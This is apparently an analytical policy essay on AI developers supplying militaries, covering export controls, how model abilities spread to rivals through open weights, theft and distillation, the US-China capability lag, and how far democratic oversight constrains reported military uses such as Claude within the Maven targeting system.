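Cloud access gives an AI developer more power to withdraw help than any arms exporter has had. If Iran's F-14s had depended on an American server, they would have stopped flying in November 1979. That power makes supplying a doubtful partner less risky, but only while the company hosts the model itself. A model installed on a government's own machines needs no spare parts, and the government can copy it for almost nothing. It loses value gradually, as better models appear.

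Governments can count chips far more easily than models because model weights are so easy to copy. A registry of serial numbers makes sense for a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, but a copy of a model's weights gives customs officers no physical object to find. In November, BIS decided to keep and extend the chip controls but drop the one on weights. That decision is consistent with this difference, whatever BIS's reasons were, but it leaves the strongest models without their own entry on the control list.

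The control list is a poor fit for AI models because it describes products by technical features. An exporter can check a chip's processing performance, but the same model can improve a missile's guidance code and write a hospital's staff rota. Governments have already had this problem with software. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control "intrusion software", meaning tools that break into computers. Security researchers protested that the wording also covered finding and reporting flaws, and the members added exceptions in 2017.

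Rules about purpose fit better. The biological treaty's test of peaceful justification doesn't require a list of dangerous germs, and the American rule on defense services covers any form of help with a weapon. A developer whose model helped a foreign ministry design a warhead might well be providing such a service, though no well-known case has tested this. The Harvard Law Review essay describes a related theory from Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. Under this theory, solving a missile problem for a user in China would be an export. No official could license billions of answers in advance, so the developer would have to build the rule into its filters.

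Filters and logs also make conduct-based rules more practical for AI than they have been for arms. Once Britain had delivered bombs to Saudi Arabia, it had to judge their use from news reports, Saudi accounts and its own intelligence. A developer that hosts its model can see many of the requests and could notice when a ministry's questions turned from air defence to planning an invasion. It can't see requests on the classified networks where armed forces do their most sensitive work. Anthropic, for example, could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude there. Under the Arms Trade Treaty's approach, a supplier that can't monitor use would need better evidence about the customer before the sale.

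## Does help given to an ally stay with the ally?

Even if a company monitors how an allied ministry uses its model, others may gain the same ability. The entente strategy works only if the coalition can keep most of what AI companies give it from spreading, at least for long enough to matter. People who want companies to refuse every military often assume that an ability a company withholds will stay out of weapons programs. Both positions therefore rely on assumptions about how quickly AI spreads between countries.

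### How the ability spreads

The simplest way for help to reach a rival is for a company to publish its model's weights. In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* that six Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early version of Llama. Two of their three institutions belonged to the main research academy of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers wanted ChatBIT to process intelligence and support operational decisions, and later to help with strategic planning and command. Meta called this use "unauthorized" but had little power to stop it.

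ChatBIT probably achieved little. Its makers claimed that it beat models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they measured this. They had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogues, which a Meta vice-president, Joelle Pineau, called "a drop in the ocean". The case is good evidence that PLA researchers could get an American model and adapt it, but weak evidence that they gained anything useful by doing so. It is also out of date, because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese and the PLA has much less reason to use Meta's.

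Stealing the weights of a closed model would give a rival the model without its filters. Meta gave the original LLaMA only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. There is little public evidence that any government has stolen a frontier model's weights, although a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet. Military customers add to this risk when they install a model on their own machines. Suppose each installation has a 2% chance a year of losing its weights. Over five years, one installation would have about a 10% chance of a theft, and ten would have about a 64% chance of at least one. A company that serves an ally only through its own cloud adds no new copies.

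A rival can also distil a closed model by training a smaller one on its answers. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, found that military researchers had done this with OpenAI and Anthropic models. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, a fuller copy of the story, describes a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit that used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. The unit then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could work with sensitive code inside military networks. Researchers at a university with close ties to the weapons industry used Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a system that monitors social media.

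GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Haiku was the smallest model in its family, so these cases do not show that the PLA has copied the newest abilities. Some of the work in the review need not involve American models at all. For example, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation, a common engineering technique, to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone. Distilled models pick up only some of the original's abilities. Chinese military researchers also worry about distillation, and in January 2026 a group at the Army Engineering University proposed ways to stop others from copying models through their answers.

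Since Anthropic doesn't sell in China, users there need a middleman or a false identity. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, partly through resellers, to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. China rejects such American accusations. According to NDTV, it says that American firms have done similar things and that Washington is pursuing AI "hegemonism". Moonshot denies that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Anthropic's rule against Chinese-owned firms stops subsidiaries that declare their owners, but it does little to stop a shell company that hides them.

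All these cases of distillation relied on ordinary commercial access. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI had refused every Pentagon contract, the PLA's researchers could still have queried their models.

### China's own models

The PLA can also use Chinese models, which no American company can withhold. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, PLA experts hope to use DeepSeek throughout the military's command, communications and intelligence systems, partly because it can run on Huawei's chips. A 2025 Reuters analysis, summarised by The Decoder, found DeepSeek named in several PLA procurement documents. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a DeepSeek-based system had analysed 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours, but that speed is not evidence that the analysis was good.

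*China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) describes a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. The committees cited procurement records in which the PLA sought servers to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. They also reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of another Chinese developer, Zhipu, but what they discussed is unknown. The committees want Washington to restrict Chinese AI, so they had a motive to stress the danger, but their account fits the earlier research.

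Foreign armies can use these models too. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers of strong models that anyone can download.

### How far behind are open and Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index. Its *Open-weight models* (May 2026) estimated how far the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January. Inc. Russia reported that in April American government testers compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the leading American systems. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that in October Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. The most recent figures are in Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026),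 which cites an Epoch comparison between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| US government testers, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Top Chinese and American scores on LiveBench | 3% of the score |
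| Epoch AI, cited by Ahmed, November 2026 | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Ahmed also cites a Mozilla estimate of three to six months, and warns that the lag could reach nine as American companies get better at protecting their models from copying. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) used the 3% figure instead, calling it the lowest on record. That figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4, and a few points near the top of a test can represent anywhere from a week to a year of progress. Epoch AI's estimate of four months, up from three in an earlier estimate, compares open models with closed ones from any country. It is a fair guide to China's lag only because the best open models are Chinese.

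The real gap may be larger, because developers can tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private ones. If that applies to Epoch's index, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months. However, outside companies sometimes host open models badly, which may make the gap on private tests look larger than it is.

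A lag of four to nine months is a reasonable estimate for general ability, but only a rough guide to how far behind a Chinese missile laboratory would be, because none of these tests measures weapons work.

### What a lead of four months is worth

Suppose an ally and a rival each start a weapons project that would take four years, or 48 months, without AI. The ally has the best American model from the first day, and the rival gets an equally good one four months later. If the model makes engineers *k* times as fast, the ally finishes in 48/*k* months. The rival works at the old speed for four months and does the remaining 44 months of work faster, so it finishes in 4 + 44/*k* months. The ally's lead is:

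4 × (1 − 1/*k*) months

The speed-ups here are invented, and the last column uses a longer lag.

| Speed with the model | Ally finishes in | Rival, 4 months behind, finishes in | Rival, 8 months behind, finishes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 24 months | 26 months | 28 months |
| Four times as fast | 12 months | 15 months | 18 months |

If the rival stays four months behind, the ally's model can give it a lead of at most four months, however useful the model is. This is true even if models keep improving, because the rival's engineers can do whatever the ally's engineers could do four months earlier.

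First, the spread of models weakens the case for a lasting advantage. In the first row the ally saves 24 months but ends up only two months ahead, so the model has mostly made both weapons arrive sooner. This is a serious problem for Amodei's hope of "robust military superiority", at least for projects that take years. A lasting lead would have to come from something that spreads more slowly than models do, such as computing power, factories or secret test data. Computing power is the best candidate. Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for AI chips rose from under 10% before the 2022 export controls to nearly 50% in three years, according to an essay from the Harvard Kennedy School, but Huawei's total capacity is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

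A short lead matters more when the work takes little time. Intruders can use a software flaw within days, so a four-month lead in finding flaws could decide a cyber operation. But the ally would have to use that lead quickly, which may be a reason to worry about such leads.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible" so that democracies have room to slow down, but without a target for its size, the same argument can justify racing indefinitely.

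The second conclusion is that spread weakens the claim that refusing to help would keep the ability out of use. If every American company refused, the ally could download an open model four months later and finish the weapon in 26 months instead of 24. A refusal by one company would delay the weapon even less. A company may still have reasons to refuse. Its own engineers, or a model trained on classified data, may provide help that no public model can match, and it may not want to take part in something that will happen anyway. If every leading developer, including those in China, agreed to withhold an ability, it could stay out of use for as long as they all kept to the agreement.

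The same calculation applies to the rival, since refusing Chinese customers delays them by only about two months in this example. The excuse that someone else would supply the Pentagon could therefore equally be used to justify supplying the PLA.

### How rivals react

Capabilities take months to spread, but a rival can react as soon as it sees what an American model can do. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes how the PLA, which usually learns from other countries' wars, held high-level seminars on the match. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the science and technology commission of China's top military body, said the world was "on the eve of a new scientific and technological revolution". Some PLA thinkers expected fighting to become too fast for people to follow, which would make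 human control of weapons a liability.

Wenquan Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* tests this reaction using more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining comparable cases that the event did not affect. The PLA published significantly more about military AI after the AlphaGo match than this comparison predicted, and Xiao calls the match a "Sputnik moment" for China. The study measured publications, so it can't show how much the PLA's forces changed.

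Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, quote Xiao's finding that Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between DeepMind's abilities and American state power. AlphaGo had no military purpose, and its makers worked in London. So a company that turns down defence contracts may still alarm a rival by building a strong model. Contracts probably add to the alarm. Patell and Guest cite the Pentagon's awards of July 2025 as evidence that the government wants to buy military abilities from AI companies. They also warn that adversaries may imagine close links even where few exist.

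China's statements combine warnings about American dominance with plans to compete. In December 2021 the Chinese government submitted a position paper on military AI to the United Nations, urging countries, especially the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage. But President Xi Jinping has told Communist Party congresses that the PLA must "accelerate development of military intelligentization", the Chinese term for warfare built around AI. In January 2025 the PLA's newspaper ran a full-page article on how human-level AI would change war, according to *PLA Daily translation* (2026). Chinese academics can sound more conciliatory. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025) that China and the United States have a "special responsibility" to govern military AI and protect civilians from it, though she thinks their rivalry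 makes real dialogue hard.

To calm this reaction, the American government would need to make promises that China could believe. Patell and Guest examine an extreme case, in which the United States gains such a lead in AI that it could threaten another country's survival. That country might then start a war to stop the United States. They model the promise as a game in which the other country doesn't know whether the American government is restrained or aggressive.

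A public pledge works in this model only if the United States would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. Loss of reputation is unlikely to be enough, because a country that dominated the world would have little need for other countries' good opinion. Spending money upfront to show good faith doesn't work either, because an aggressive government would gladly pay to avoid being attacked before it was ready. Escrow is more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country, which would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its pledge. But a country with very powerful AI might be able to take the chips back, or be so rich that it wouldn't miss them.

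Even a sincere promise can fail because governments change. In the model, the adversary holds back only if the chance that a restrained government later turns aggressive is no more than *c*/*V*, where *c* is the harm to the adversary from a war now and *V* is the harm from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the adversary does better to go to war when that chance is above 10%. Few Chinese planners would put the chance of a more aggressive American president at 10% or less.

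The strongest signal would be AI that couldn't help with such an attack or would always refuse to. But developers can't yet make refusals reliable, and China would need to be sure that the United States had no secret data centres training other models. A weaker signal would be to include respect for other countries' sovereignty in the published documents that define how a model should behave. Patell and Guest think that most of these measures would fail alone but that several together might work, especially if the adversary doubts that a decisive lead is possible. Ordinary military help is much less threatening than the case they model, so it probably needs less reassurance. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that binding commitments between Washington and Beijing on systems that advise commanders are unlikely, but that continued talks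 could establish minimum technical standards.

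## Does democratic oversight limit what allied militaries do with the help?

If a rival can match an AI model within months, the lead that model gives an ally is a weak reason to help only allies. A better reason would be that democracies use the same ability more carefully, but that depends on whether oversight covers the particular use. Someone outside the unit running the model has to know what the unit does with it, and the law has to forbid the worst uses clearly enough to be applied. Someone also needs the power to stop a forbidden use, and the people responsible have to face consequences. Elections alone don't ensure any of this, because voters can't punish a decision they never hear about.

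### Commercial models in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, hours after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built on the Pentagon project that Google had left. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which draws on the Washington Post and the Guardian, reports that Maven proposed hundreds of targets with coordinates, ranked them, recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

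The US military used an AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran and assess the results of strikes, and had already used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). In June the US government said its forces had also used Grok, xAI's model, in strikes on Iran, according to AFP's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026).

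| Operation | Commercial system | Reported use | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of Maduro, January 2026 | Claude | Role unclear | Press reports |
| Iran war, from February 2026 | Claude, inside Maven | Proposing and ranking targets, assessing strikes | Unnamed sources |
| Iran war | Grok | Strikes on Iran | US government |
| Surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls, until 2025 | Microsoft Azure | Storing and analysing recordings | Leaks to journalists |

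Claude's own contribution is hard to isolate. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Maven began with image-recognition software that found and classified possible targets. Claude may therefore have proposed a target or only summarised the file on one.

Careful review of a thousand targets in a day is possible, even at an average of one every 86 seconds, because many people can work at once and planners had prepared targets in advance. At an hour per target, 125 people could check them all in one eight-hour shift. The Pentagon has enough people to do this, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. David Leslie, an ethics professor at Queen Mary University of London, raised another concern with the Guardian, that people who approve a strike may feel detached from it when a machine has done the thinking.

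On the first day, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iranian state media put the dead at 165, and later estimates said 120 children were killed. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know what role Claude had played. He also said that the use did not break Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. If he did not know what Claude had done, he could only have been judging the Pentagon's general account of how it used the model. The school might have been on the target list because of an old map, a bad model output or a human mistake, and Anthropic had no way to find out which.

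### What a supplier can see

The Pentagon restricts information on its classified networks to people who have both a security clearance and a need to know. A developer's engineers may have the clearance, but they rarely need to know which buildings are on a target list. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and even OpenAI, which runs its own filters in the cloud, accepts that its view may be limited. According to Ryan, the public has no independent way to check whether OpenAI's safeguards work.

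A middle course is technically possible. The government could keep logs on its own network for cleared reviewers like those Ryan proposes, or a filter could report how many requests it refused in each category without revealing the requests. Neither would show whether an officer had ignored a warning, but a developer would learn more from either than it did from newspaper reports about Minab.

Microsoft had more control over its Israeli customer but still learned about the problem from journalists. In May 2025 the company said a review had found no evidence so far that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. That August the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence agency, was storing recordings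 of millions of Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Most of the recordings were in a data centre in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said officers had used them to help choose bombing targets.

Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that they had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. The company relied on its own business records, which showed how much storage and AI the ministry was buying and where, and did not read the customer's data. A supplier that investigates can therefore sometimes detect misuse from its business records alone.

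Microsoft's decision is the best public example of a company enforcing its terms against an allied military, but it came late, seven weeks after the first report, and had limited effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Dutch centre within days of that report and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also kept its other business with the Israeli military. No Israeli court or parliamentary committee is known to have stopped the programme, and most of the people it recorded had no vote in Israel. The check on the programme came from sources who leaked, reporters who were free to publish, and employees who protested, some of whom Microsoft fired.

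### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on who decides to fire is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban these weapons. The 2023 requirements also include reliable performance under realistic conditions and compliance with the law of war.

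The word "appropriate" leaves a lot open. The American government told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A person can exercise that judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then finds its own targets. An officer who sends a drone to destroy any radar in a certain valley before noon could satisfy the directive without seeing the radar it attacks.

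Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials twice, before development and again before use. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack are exempt if they fire only at objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary may also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. Congress has since required the secretary to report each waiver and the reason for it within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Legislators may therefore learn of a waiver only after the weapon is in use.

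The directive would have done little about Maven. It usually exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, from senior review, and software that proposes targets for an officer to approve is at most semi-autonomous. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare has the same gap, because a person who approves a bad list of targets in a few seconds still formally satisfies both rules.

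The Pentagon has been moving towards giving AI a larger role in targeting decisions. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. The new text envisions systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future wars may require fully autonomous ones. It also warns against relying on AI without human oversight, adds material on protecting civilians, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine is not classified, but the latest public edition is from 2018.

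On 5 June, Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The instructions require respect for the chain of command and require systems that people can monitor and correct, but they do not specify how much judgment a person must exercise. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) complains that the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties, while Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) treats it as a step towards caution. Trump ordered both faster adoption and rigorous testing, so the memorandum's effect depends on which order officials follow when the two conflict.

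The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more specific rules that month. Its draft defence bill would require weapons to let operators supervise and stop them, and to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a repository of reports on failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The targeting records would be the most useful part for oversight, because investigators could use them to reconstruct what the system had presented to the officer. But the rule would not cover software like Maven if Congress applied it only to autonomous weapons.

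### Who can stop a use, and what happens afterwards

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 because it owned the servers. Trump's memorandum aims to prevent such cutoffs in the United States by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can stop, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. There is good reason for this requirement, since soldiers could die if a tool stopped working during a battle. But a strict reading might also cover a safety filter that refuses a request. Anews reports that the administration was ready to use its legal powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it during the Iran war.

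Stopping a bad use therefore falls mostly to people inside the government, and several of the checks there have weakened. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate them. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the army and air force, and said he did not want lawyers who were roadblocks to the president's orders. Military lawyers still advise on strikes, and no public evidence shows that the removals changed any decision. But a lawyer who objects now has more reason to worry about his career.

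American courts almost never review a military strike. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit over a 1998 missile attack on a Sudanese medicine factory, holding that judges could not second-guess the president's decision. Families from Minab would face the same obstacle if they sued.

The US military investigates itself, but the consequences are modest. In 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The Pentagon published a long report and disciplined 16 personnel, but brought no criminal charges. In August 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Generals defended the strike until reporters showed that the targeted driver was an aid worker. The Pentagon then admitted the mistake and punished nobody. In both cases the public learned the truth within months, which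 is valuable, but the threat of punishment was small.

### Testing that lags behind use

Oversight also needs a measure of how often a system fails. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) warns that AI companies do not yet have mature ways to test frontier models for high-stakes national security work. Checking whether strikes were lawful does not provide this measure, because a strike that follows a wrong identification can be lawful if the commander made a reasonable mistake.

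As a rule of thumb, a system that passes *n* realistic trials without a failure has a failure rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that a model misidentifies fewer than one protected site in 100 therefore takes about 300 flawless trials, and fewer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The trials have to resemble the war, with old maps and an enemy who tries to deceive the system, and testers would have to repeat many of them whenever the developer changed the model. Simulation can supply some of these trials cheaply, but only if it reproduces the errors that matter.

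In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave a rare look at whether the Pentagon's AI projects follow its guidelines on responsible AI. It surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 projects, including some that identify targets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said that their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The guidelines are only a memo, so ignoring them breaks no rule, and the office that teaches them had filled three of its ten posts by February. Most teams had taken at least first steps to comply, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are also too few to show how the rest are run.

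The Pentagon has an independent office that tests weapons before troops get them, and it is shrinking. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that Hegseth cut nearly 100 of its civilian posts in 2025. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), citing another GAO audit, reports that by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-tracked programmes. The Pentagon then asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The Senate draft would require the same office to check autonomous weapons.

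Hegseth defended the priority openly in January, saying the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Some commanders are more careful. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, told a conference that people must be confident AI will deliver violence "only where we intend", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). That is a reasonable standard, but the GAO's answers suggest the Pentagon doesn't yet know whether many of its systems meet it.

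### Oversight in China and Russia

Written principles are a poor way to compare these systems. The Pentagon adopted five for AI in 2020, including the ability to switch off AI that misbehaves. Mishra and colleagues find that China has no formal equivalent, although it has called for safety and human control at the United Nations. Russia has argued there that each state should decide for itself how to keep weapons under human control, which in practice is close to the American standard of "appropriate" human judgment. China's 2022 proposal would ban an autonomous weapon only if it met all five of its conditions. One is that nobody can stop the weapon after it starts, so the ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch.

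The differences are much larger in who can find out what a military does and object to it. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party through a commission that Xi Jinping chairs. The Party does punish senior officers, and in June 2024 it expelled two former defence ministers for corruption, but it does this to enforce honesty and loyalty to itself. No independent auditor publishes reports on Chinese military AI, and Mishra and colleagues note that Chinese companies must cooperate with state security bodies on request. A Chinese cloud company could hardly have done what Microsoft did. Most public evidence about the PLA's use of AI comes from its research papers, patents and procurement notices, which show what it wants more than what it has done. China has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has a much smaller recent record to judge than the United States.

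Russia's recent record on military accountability is bad. Since March 2022, Russians have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the armed forces. Ilya Yashin, an elected Moscow district councillor, received eight and a half years for a broadcast about the killing of civilians in Bucha. In April 2022, President Putin awarded an honorary title to the brigade that Ukraine had accused of those killings. By contrast, the American military usually denies a mistake and then investigates it, though it rarely punishes anyone.

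### How much secrecy hides

Comparing countries by their known cases of misuse is misleading, because some countries' cases are more likely to come to light. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country's forces misuse AI ten times and its press uncovers 30% of the cases. Another country's forces misuse it 40 times, and outsiders uncover 5%. The public would know of three cases in the first country and two in the second. The list of known American and Israeli failures is long partly because those countries are more open, which also makes them better customers.

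Secrecy also hides the times when oversight worked. If a military lawyer removed a school from Maven's target list in March, no newspaper reported it. So the cases are fairly good evidence that democracies expose some misuse afterwards, but they reveal little about how often anyone prevents it. Exposure can change what happens next, as when Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's services, but it can't undo a strike. A developer therefore has reason to estimate a lower chance of harmful use by the American military than by the Russian, but much less reason to treat the American chance as close to zero.

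The estimate should also depend on the task, because outsiders rarely see the results of a flawed satellite translation or logistics plan, while a bombed school leaves public evidence. If the Pentagon disclosed whether Maven had proposed the school in Minab, what the reviewing officer saw and how long the review took, suppliers would learn more about American oversight than they could from any contract.
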